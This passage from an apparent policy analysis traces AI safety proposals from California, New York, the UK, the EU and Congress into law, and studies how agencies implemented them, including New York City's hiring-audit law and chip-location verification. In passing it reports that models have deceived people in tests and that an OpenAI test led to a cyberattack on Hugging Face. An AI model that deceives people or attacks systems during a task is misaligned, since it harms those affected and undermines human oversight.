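Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, and Newsom signed it on the anniversary of his veto. In New York, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes got the RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Technology companies lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, a little over a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws, but only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with wording close to California's.

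| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
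| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |

The parts that survived are close to what the leading companies had already promised in Seoul. Those that disappeared would have let outsiders check a company's work or stop a release. American cities had similarly adopted improvements to letters they already sent but dropped new letters.

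One of those parts, outside checks, returned in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills described in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029. SB 813 resembles a 2019 proposal by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield for a market of government-licensed private regulators. Neither bill requires developers to be able to shut a model down.

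Research clearly contributed something. METR and Anthropic supplied a template, and the expert report gave Governor Newsom, who had rejected SB 1047, a reason to sign another bill. But he chose the experts after deciding that SB 1047 went too far, so their report may have justified the compromise as much as it caused it.

### Government bodies that test AI models

In August 2021 Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher, published a paper arguing that governments should measure and monitor AI systems themselves. Officials with their own test results would depend less on companies' claims and could notice problems earlier. The paper attracted little public attention for more than a year.

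ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the following spring hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed public warnings about AI. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just written in the Financial Times about a race towards "God-like AI". Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November.

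British ministers didn't need legislation to create the institute, because they can set up and fund a unit inside a department. Opposition was mild. Some academics and campaigners thought the government was neglecting present harms such as discrimination, but companies had little to fear from tests they could refuse. This route was fast, but it left the institute without the power to demand a model or block a release, so its work depends on developers' cooperation. In February 2025 a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. By then, governments in Japan, Singapore, Canada and elsewhere had copied the idea.

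The American institute began at almost the same time. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced it two days after President Biden's executive order, and the Commerce Department placed it inside NIST. Supporters in Congress then tried to give it a basis in law through the Future of AI Innovation Act. The bill was bipartisan and had industry backing, but Axios (2024) reported that Cruz and a few other Republican senators had kept it and similar measures out of must-pass legislation. Cruz saw them as an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach.

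The bill failed even though the companies supported it, which counts against the view that organised interests get what they want. The failure fits better with Jacobson and colleagues' finding that proposals become harder to pass once politicians associate them with one party.

The institute outlived the executive order, but in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and emphasised standards and national security. By November 2026 the Center for Data Innovation was referring to a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence at NIST, apparently the same body under a third name. If a minister can create a unit with an announcement, the next minister can rename it, redirect it or deprive it of staff, as the centre's recent loss of directors suggests.

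The 2021 paper's influence is hard to judge. Whittlestone had moved to a London think tank that advised the government, so the paper could plausibly have reached ministers. Yet a prime minister who had just become alarmed about AI might have thought of testing it without any paper. Research probably made more difference to what the institute did, because the institute could hire people who already knew how to design tests.

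### The windfall clause

In January 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors proposed that AI companies sign a "windfall clause", a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits became enormous. The co-authors included Flynn, Leung, Dafoe and Garfinkel, whose ideas had appeared in Flynn's 2017 post.

The proposal measures profits against the output of the whole world economy and, like an income tax, charges higher rates on higher slices. Suppose that world output is $120 trillion, and that a company promises nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of it, 1 percent on profits between there and 1 percent, and 20 percent on anything above. If it earns $2.4 trillion in a year, it owes:

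0.01 × ($1.2 trillion − $0.12 trillion) + 0.2 × ($2.4 trillion − $1.2 trillion) = about $251 billion

A company with profits of $130 billion, roughly what Google's parent earned in 2025, would owe only $100 million. A developer could therefore sign at almost no immediate cost and gain goodwill from employees, governments and the public. O'Keefe and his co-authors also argued that directors could lawfully agree to the clause under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated.

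This is nearly a full mechanism, because it covers the board's authority to act and its reasons for agreeing. No leading developer is known to have signed.

Nobody campaigned against the clause, because boards could ignore it without facing a deadline, penalty or public pressure. No event comparable to the launch of ChatGPT made the distribution of AI profits urgent. Green-Lowe counted it among his orphaned policies, but even a good advocate would have had to persuade shareholders to give up money that no law could take from them.

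OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and committed the rest to the nonprofit that controlled it. When it restructured in 2025, it removed the cap and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's shares instead. That stake is worth a great deal, but the company dropped the original promise once it made raising money harder. A windfall clause would face the same problem, because those who would have to pay could try to renegotiate before the large profits arrived.

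The aim of sharing AI companies' wealth with the public has moved into ordinary politics. The populist alliance that the Center for Data Innovation described might tax AI companies and create a sovereign wealth fund to give the public a stake in them. A tax doesn't depend on a company's consent, but it would cause the kind of national conflict that Lowi expected from redistribution.

### Federal bills in December 2026

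Congress had passed no general law on AI safety by early December 2026. In 2023 Senator Schumer organised a series of meetings on the subject for senators. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that he made a serious mistake by holding much of this work in private. Hickok and Rotenberg's organisation had objected at the time. In 2024 four senators from both parties published a plan for overseeing frontier models (Sen. Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). The plan focused on preventing foreign adversaries and criminals from misusing AI, and it did not become law.

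The best recent chance for a safety law came in September 2026. In July a test by OpenAI had led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, and in early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. LaCasse relayed claims from people familiar with the talks that Coxon's resignation was the main reason Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill. OpenAI was also lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Cruz chaired the committee that would handle the bill. IAPP had reported that he was considering a committee session on AI bills as early as July and wanted to include only bills with "a real chance of passing into law".

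The draft would have given developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Any government attempt to block a release would have involved the federal courts, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). Negotiators also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). In return, the law would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

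The talks stalled within three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce the bill the following week. By the next day, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had publicly raised concerns, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute about how far the bill should go. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the parties still did not agree on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait for the short session after the election. An unconfirmed report relayed by the market news service Newsquawk attributed the delay to disagreements with Anthropic.

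In Kingdon's terms, there was a problem and political will before there was an agreed proposal. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill at the time. Because senators had other texts available, more drafting alone would probably not have been enough.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Their summary of the bill defines the banned technology as a system that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Developers would have to pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.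 Companies that tried to evade the ban could face a "corporate death penalty".

According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Researchers have caught existing models deceiving people in tests, so the ban, read literally, might cover products now on sale. The sponsors would need a precise definition and a reliable test, which researchers could supply.

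Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence divided people who worry about AI. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but said it preferred a more measured approach. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress.

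More than half of voters in the November elections called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to exit polls that Hickok and Rotenberg cite. AI then became an issue in the contest to lead the new Democratic majority in the Senate. Sen. John Hickenlooper complained in a letter that the Senate was "acting too slowly". He asked the candidates for a plan that included outside evaluation of AI models, and asked them to consider a ban on AI that improves itself (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer, answered with proposals for mandatory independent evaluation, liability for developers and a joint congressional committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). In the House, two Democrats and a Republican are starting a caucus on AI safety, according to Newsweek (2026, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress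 With New Bipartisan Caucus*).

Researchers have promoted independent evaluation of models for years, and people who could put it in a bill now support it. But the president could veto that bill, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, and his administration prefers light regulation. Hickenlooper expects the Democrats to hold at most 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. Even if all 56 agreed, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster, and 11 Republicans plus two-thirds of the House to override a veto.

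### What separates the successes from the failures

These cases are not enough to isolate the effect of research. There are few of them, and people remember them partly because somebody recorded where the ideas came from. Governments may also have adopted proposals whose origins nobody noted. And nobody can know how California's 2025 session would have gone without the expert report.

The lack of a settled strategy did not stop proposals from becoming policy, but it may have affected which ones did. Publishing safety plans and testing models both produce information, and people can support them whether they want AI progress to speed up or slow down. A ban on superintelligence requires much more agreement about the danger.

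Governments created institutes even though they lacked tools, partly to develop the missing tests. Political knowledge mattered more in California, where Wiener waited for a report from the governor's advisers and then used its recommendations. His success on the second attempt and the defeat of the ban on state laws both support Green-Lowe's case for persistent advocacy.

Organised interests most clearly affected the content of the state laws. Companies could not prevent California and New York from legislating, but leading developers had already accepted most of the duties in the final versions. The windfall clause would have committed companies to giving money rather than information, and it failed without any lobbying against it.

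The proposals also differed in whose approval they needed. Sunak could create an institute on his own authority, while Wiener's bill needed the approval of two chambers and a governor. Federal legislation also needs enough votes to overcome a filibuster. Early researchers therefore had good reason to write proposals that ministers and agencies could adopt alone. But the American institute had three names in about three years, which shows why its supporters wanted a law as well.

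## What happens to AI rules after they are adopted

A statute is harder to undo than a minister's announcement, but officials still have to carry it out. In 2020 the US Congress gave the government's personnel office until July 2022 to create a job category for AI specialists and estimate how many each agency needed. The office had done neither when three researchers checked that autumn.

### Federal duties

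In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) examined the AI in Government Act and two executive orders that President Trump signed in 2019 and 2020. They listed every instruction to a federal body in the three texts and searched for public evidence of compliance. When an instruction was ambiguous, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt. They could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of the 45 requirements.

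| Source of the duty | Implemented | Not implemented | Impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on AI leadership | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| 2020 order on trustworthy AI | 13% | 13% | 75% |
| AI in Government Act | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| All 45 requirements | 27% | 16% | 58% |

These figures follow the study's text because the column headings in its published table appear to be swapped. Officials met none of the statute's four deadlines, the worst record of the three. Agencies won't necessarily comply with a law sooner than an order, even though the law may last longer.

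Lawrence and colleagues looked more closely at two duties. The 2019 order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for how they would regulate AI. Five of the 41 agencies that probably had this duty had published a plan. The Department of Energy's plan had the word "None" in every section, while the Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that let it regulate AI.

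The 2020 order required agencies to publish yearly inventories of the AI they used. Of 220 agencies, 76 percent had not done so. Many may have had no AI to list, but 47 percent of the 49 agencies already known to use it had not published an inventory either. The published inventories had gaps. The Department of Homeland Security did not list the facial recognition system that its border agency uses on travellers, although the agency had a public website about it.

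Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leaders, made worse by vague instructions. The evidence of vagueness is strong. The 2019 order did not make clear which agencies had to write a plan, and the researchers got no answer when they asked a member of the committee responsible. The evidence on staffing is less direct, because the study did not measure it. But its figures imply that 47 of the 125 agencies with more than 400 employees had published their uses of AI, compared with 5 of the 95 smaller ones, though smaller agencies probably also use less AI.

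Agencies give a similar explanation, though they have an obvious interest in blaming their budgets. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a later review of newer duties, found that 28 of the 42 agencies that had filed compliance plans named barriers to using AI responsibly, most often a lack of money, staff and technical infrastructure. It also found that 25 agencies were writing guidance on generative AI, but only 14 specified any safeguards and only nine explained how they put them into practice.

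Sending a draft to 20 agencies and asking each whether it was covered could have revealed the vagueness before the orders took effect. There is little evidence that anyone tested the federal wording this way, despite an earlier warning from New York City. A task force on automated decisions there had split, largely because its members could not agree on what counted as an automated decision. Checking afterwards may have helped, since eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation after Lawrence and colleagues released their findings in December 2022.

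### Grants without conditions

Some failures come from what a rule leaves out. The US housing department gave public housing officials money for security cameras to reduce crime, and some of them used the cameras with facial recognition to track their tenants. Members of Congress asked the department to intervene, but the officials had broken no rule. The department banned automated surveillance only in later grants, because an agency can rarely add conditions once it has awarded the money.

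In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) searched 40,514 federal notices inviting grant applications between 2009 and 2024 for conditions on AI. They found 407 opportunities that funded AI or encouraged applicants to use it. Only nine of these, about 2 percent, had judging criteria or conditions specific to AI. The search used terms such as "machine learning", so it could have missed a notice that restricted facial recognition without calling it AI. Such omissions are unlikely to explain most of the difference between 407 and nine.

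When the Biden administration was drafting its rules for agencies' own use of AI, advocacy groups asked it to apply the same safeguards to grants. The final memo exempted grants, and so did the Trump administration's replacement. Officials knew how to attach conditions to grants, because the Biden administration's biosecurity policy did so for research grants. They seem to have decided against it for AI, and more research on grants would probably not have changed the rules.

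### Responsibility spread across offices

In other cases, every office does its part, but nobody is responsible for finishing the work. *Between Niti and Nyaya* describes this in North Carolina, using interviews with nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and a close reading of state AI documents.

A state framework requires agencies to notify people whom their AI may affect, but by its own terms it creates no enforceable right. If an agency uses AI to help assess a claim for food aid, it must tell the claimant, but she can't use the framework to force it to. She can still appeal the decision under ordinary welfare law, but if she doesn't know that AI was involved, she has little reason to ask whether it made a mistake.

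Several bodies would have to act to change this. In September 2025, the governor issued an executive order telling agencies to create oversight teams and list their high-risk systems. Only the legislature can give people a right to sue. The council can only advise, and one member noted that its road map contains recommendations, while the budget contains mandates. The road map, dated July 2026, gives each of its 25 recommendations an owner and a date, but it doesn't name a statute, budget line or contract clause that would make the missing protections binding for the state's own systems.

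Council members attributed the gaps mostly to limited staff and authority. They helped produce the plan, so they may see its omissions as unavoidable, and the study did not interview the agency staff who have to carry it out. Some protections may still take effect on time, because several of the road map's dates fall after the researchers stopped collecting evidence in September. The members already understood the difficulty while writing the plan, so research was not needed to predict it.

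### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021 and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check it every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

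The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common reason to investigate. The New York law requires employers to publish the ratio, but not to improve it.

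For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour searching each of 391 employers' websites. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City.

The figures can't show that about 95 percent of employers broke the law, because some employers don't use such tools, and some may send the notice only after a person applies, which the students did not do. Others may have decided that the law did not apply to them. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said it didn't. The researchers use the term "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation.

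This is because the law covers only software that "substantially assists or replaces" a person's judgement, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, defined that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

Suppose two companies use the same program to score job applicants. The first gives the score a weight of 50 percent, the interview 30 percent and the CV 20 percent, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 35 percent and the interview 40 percent, so it doesn't need one unless it lets the score overrule the other factors. Only each company knows its weights, and it can change them. Someone who applies to both companies could be scored by the same program but protected by the law at only one of them.

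Employers also had a financial reason not to publish bad results. The largest fine for one violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost much more. Only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

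The department did little to counter this. It relied mainly on complaints, though applicants could rarely know they had grounds to complain. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit that called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem when it checked the published audits of 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The department had not consulted the city's own technology office, which had the expertise to help it avoid some of its mistakes.

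Critics saw the problem with the definition before enforcement began. Alexandra Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the New York Times in May 2023 that the city had watered the law down. CIO Dive reported that the department had by then held two public hearings and revised its draft twice, so it had several chances to fix the wording. Researchers could also have tested how much the wording mattered, for instance by asking employers how they would classify their own tools under the draft, but no one seems to have done so.

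The law has had some effect. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it had stopped using AI hiring tools for jobs in the city, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others that had avoided them even without enforcement. It is unknown whether applicants benefited, since human recruiters can also be biased and don't have to publish their ratios.

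Enforcement may now improve. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale tells companies in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect tougher investigations from a new commissioner with more money and staff. The New York City Council also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees in *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), though the study would have been more useful in 2021.

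### Revocation

President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the order's reports on large training runs routine, but never issued the final version. A finished regulation would have taken longer to remove, because an agency normally has to consult the public before repealing one.

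Some of the policies that followed from the order survived, and others were dropped. Under a 2024 memo, federal agencies had to notify people affected by AI and offer them an opt-out, human review and an appeal. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya*, the memo's replacement in April 2025 kept the inventories, appeals and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out. The inventories have lasted under three administrations. Trump introduced them in 2020, and Congress wrote them into a defence act two years later, so they had support from both parties and a basis in law.

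The revocation of Biden's order was easy to foresee. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised it, and any president can cancel a predecessor's order. Two months before Biden signed the order, Lawrence and colleagues had suggested that agencies may put less effort into policies they don't expect to last. But foreseeing the revocation would not necessarily have led to a better choice, because Republicans controlled the House and a bill with the same content would probably have failed. The administration could more realistically have started the regulation on training runs earlier.

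### Postponement

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Its strictest rules for ordinary uses of AI cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. In 2026 the EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 through an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744.

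The official reason was that companies lacked technical standards. The Act states its duties in general terms, for example that training data should be representative. European standards bodies then turn these duties into detailed specifications, and a company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies. Without one, each company has to guess what regulators will accept. The standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline. Many governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act.

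Researchers predicted this well before adoption. Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned in January 2023 that the Act would rely on standards that did not yet exist. Legislators could have tied the starting date to when the standards were finished, but companies sit on the committees that write the standards and might then have had reason to slow the work down. The Commission proposed such a link in 2025, with a final deadline, but Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates.

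A postponement also gives opponents time to change the rule. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in May 2024, to take effect in February 2026. Legislators moved the date to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced the law before its original duties had applied to anyone. The European rules have kept most of their content so far, but companies now have another year to ask for exceptions.

### Early enforcement in California and Europe

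California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines under it, and there is no publicly known case. The law came closest to a test in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. The framework required these safeguards for models that were highly capable at hacking and could also act alone for long periods. OpenAI replied that it had no evidence the model could act alone for that long, that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had complied.

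California's SB 53 has a problem similar to New York's. It requires a company to follow its published framework, but the company writes the framework and is usually the first to interpret it. An outside auditor could have given a second opinion. Legislators knew this, because SB 1047 would have required yearly audits.

The public also can't yet see how well incident reporting works. Developers send their reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish anonymized summaries starting in January 2027. A low number of reports could mean that there were few incidents, that companies did not report them, or that the law did not cover them.

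The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026. Its AI Office planned to help companies comply during the first year. For models already on sale before the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply. In January 2026, after the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms that it could already enforce.

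No fines under the new rules are publicly known, but four months is too short a time to call enforcement weak. The first large fine under the EU's data protection law, €50 million against Google, came eight months after the law took effect in May 2018. A better early sign would be whether the Commission asks developers for documents and tests models itself, though it may do so without telling the public.

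### Whether this is ordinary

Laws in many fields take effect late or only in part. Lawrence and colleagues concede that AI may be no different, and say that few studies of other fields are directly comparable. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, offers a rough comparison. After three years, regulators had finished about 39 percent of the roughly 400 rules the act required, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

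That is only a little better than the 27 percent for the federal AI duties, many of which may have been carried out without leaving public evidence. But a banking regulator had to analyse costs, answer thousands of comments and prepare for lawsuits, while many of the AI duties only required an agency to write a plan or a list. The reply is right that missed deadlines are common, but that doesn't explain why agencies failed at such easy tasks.

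New York City's hiring law can be compared more closely with the city's pay transparency law, which has required employers to state a pay range in job advertisements since November 2022. Pay ranges soon became common, even though many employers would rather not publish them. Anyone who reads an advertisement can see whether the range is missing, and employers can't avoid the duty by describing their decisions differently. The two laws differ in other ways, such as the cost of compliance, but the contrast suggests that the hiring law's design was a major reason it failed.

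Ordinary delays may also do more harm in AI than in banking. The computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year by the central estimate, or about elevenfold over 16 months, the length of the main European postponement. This matters less for the high-risk rules than for rules on the most advanced models, because a hiring tool doesn't have to be advanced to discriminate. A regulator of the most advanced models that took as long as the banking agencies did would be enforcing rules written for models that few people still used.

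## What research aimed at implementation would contain

Several of these failures were visible before the rules took effect, and asking the people affected how they interpreted the drafts might have prevented some of them. Implementation research would make such checks a normal part of proposing a policy. Most suggestions for this research fall into seven kinds of work.

| Work | Who can do it | What it yields |
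|---|---|---|
| Mapping legal authority | Lawyers, former officials | The office that can act and the statute that lets it |
| Drafting | Lawyers, policy researchers | A bill, rule, contract clause or letter ready to sign |
| Costing and staffing | Budget analysts, agency staff | The number of posts and the money needed |
| Checking the technology | Engineers, including those at the companies affected | Evidence that the tool works, or a reason to wait |
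| Assessing support and opposition | Political scientists, advocates | Likely sponsors, likely objections and possible trades |
| Rehearsing the rule | Officials and companies that would have to follow it | A list of loopholes and unclear words |
| Planning the evaluation | Economists, statisticians | A measure of success and a baseline from before the rule |

### Drafting as a way to find problems

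Green-Lowe wanted researchers to write the actual document, whether that was a bill, a clause for a company's charter or a letter for an official to sign. A useful bill can be three pages long. Drafters can learn the style from a $50 textbook, use existing documents as templates and ask a language model to look for mistakes. The formatting doesn't have to be perfect, because congressional staff usually send bills to the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers finish the text.

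He thought a major advantage of drafting was that the drafter has to decide who does what. To decide where to put the office in the Center for AI Policy's model law, his team studied how the departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security were organised. They talked to employees of NIST, the standards agency, and learned that it was reluctant. He thought a literature review would not have revealed this, because academics seldom write about what NIST wants. The team concluded that Commerce would need a new regulatory office. Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same thing in December 2024.

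Researchers who don't want to draft a bill can still write a specific paper. Green-Lowe's model for this was "An Early Warning System for AI", from the Federation of American Scientists, which gives a budget, a staffing estimate, a location in government for the new office and a step-by-step account of who would do what. It has no legal text, but a legislator who liked it could hand it to the Office of Legislative Counsel to turn into a bill. A paper that weighs several options without choosing one leaves the choice to a staffer who probably has no time to make it.

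A drafter might invent a number because the text needs one, and legislators might then keep it for years, as may have happened with the 10^26 threshold for training compute. A good draft would distinguish figures based on evidence from placeholders.

### Rehearsing a rule

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used language models to compare combinations of policies before anyone adopts them. They chose three harms that generative AI might cause through the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. In earlier work, members of the public had read short stories about these harms, set about five years in the future, and suggested remedies. The public's 31 different suggestions for political manipulation can be combined in 2^31, or about 2.1 billion, ways.

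For each combination it tries, the software has a language model rewrite the stories as if those policies were in force. A model that the researchers had adjusted to match the public's ratings then judges how severe the harm is and how many people it affects. The combination's score is:

score = *α* × harm reduction − *β* × cost + *γ* × public support

The user chooses the three weights. Within harm reduction, severity counts for 65 percent and the number of people for 35 percent. If the severity rating falls from 4 to 3 and the number-of-people rating falls from 4 to 3.5, harm reduction is 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5, or 0.825. A genetic algorithm searches for high-scoring combinations by repeatedly keeping the best ones and mixing them, which avoids trying all 2.1 billion.

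With equal weights, the search selected only a few cheap and popular policies. When harm reduction had the largest weight, it selected many more. One of the public's favourite policies was requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI, which the experts rated as cheap. Legal action against news organisations that spread fake news also had a fair amount of support, but at least one expert thought it was legally or technically impossible.

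The experts were the researchers themselves, who rated costs on a three-point scale and agreed with each other only moderately. Barnett and colleagues also note that they measure perceived rather than actual harm. The method can help people choose which ideas to work on, but it would probably miss the kind of flaw that ruined New York's law. A story about life under a disclosure rule is unlikely to include a city department that defines the duty so narrowly that it applies to few companies.

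An exercise with people is better suited to finding unclear definitions and loopholes in a draft rule. The organiser could give officials and companies the draft and ten invented cases, and ask each separately whether the rule applies in each case. If they disagree, the definition needs work. Another group could try to evade the rule as cheaply as possible. Language models playing the affected parties might find some of the same loopholes for less money, but people whose business depends on the answer would probably find more.

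### Finding out where the chips are

Training the most capable models takes thousands of advanced chips, and American law restricts their sale to China. Many people have therefore suggested that the government should know where these chips are. Green-Lowe used this idea to show what he meant by a specific proposal. In the vague version, the government "could require owners of advanced AI chips to register their location". In his version, the Department of Energy would hire three full-time agents to collect and analyse annual reports on the location of all Nvidia H100 and A100 chips. He offered this as an illustration, not a finished plan, and several parts of it change once someone works through them.

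**Authority.** The Department of Energy oversees the national laboratories, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of Commerce, administers the controls on chip exports, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *AI policy in the US government*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set conditions on chips that leave the country and on later transfers abroad. It gives much less authority over chips that stay in the United States, which probably has most of the world's AI computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require owners of very large computing clusters to report their location. A lasting requirement for domestic chips would need a new statute, so the easiest version covers only exports.

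**Definitions.** A rule that named the H100 and A100 would miss Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, and variants like the A800. A safer definition would use the export control classifications that officials already maintain: 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them.

The exporter knows who first bought a chip, and the operator of the data centre knows where it is now. The operator could lie, so both should report serial numbers and the bureau should compare them. They should report every quarter, because with annual reports a chip could be missing for almost a year before anyone noticed.

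**Verification.** Paper reports need a check. One method is a ping, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message and the chip replies using a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up, so the chip can only seem farther away than it is. The method fails if someone copies the chip's key, and it is less useful in a city such as Hanoi, which is close to the Chinese border.

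Inspectors can check what pings miss without examining every chip. If a share *d* of the chips is missing and inspectors look for *n* serial numbers chosen at random, the chance that they find nothing wrong is about (1 − *d*)^*n*. With 1 percent missing, checking 300 serial numbers gives a 95 percent chance of discovering at least one missing chip, even at a site with 10,000 chips. The operator must have little warning, though, or it could borrow chips for the inspection.

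**Penalties.** Export law already allows civil fines of up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For 1,000 smuggled chips worth $30,000 each, the maximum would be $60 million. A foreign shell company might never pay, so the bureau should also be able to stop future shipments to an operator that refuses an inspection.

**Budget.** Suppose 1,000 sites abroad hold these chips and an analyst needs an hour to read each quarterly report. That is 4,000 hours a year, or a little over two full-time jobs, so Green-Lowe's three agents could read the reports but could not also do the inspections. Sending two inspectors to each of 200 sites a year for a week would take 400 weeks of work, or ten inspectors who each travel for 40 weeks.

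| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 3 × $250,000 | $0.75 million |
| Inspectors | 10 × $250,000 | $2.5 million |
| Travel | 200 visits × $10,000 | $2 million |
| Database and ping servers | Rough guess | $2 million |
| Total | | $7.25 million |

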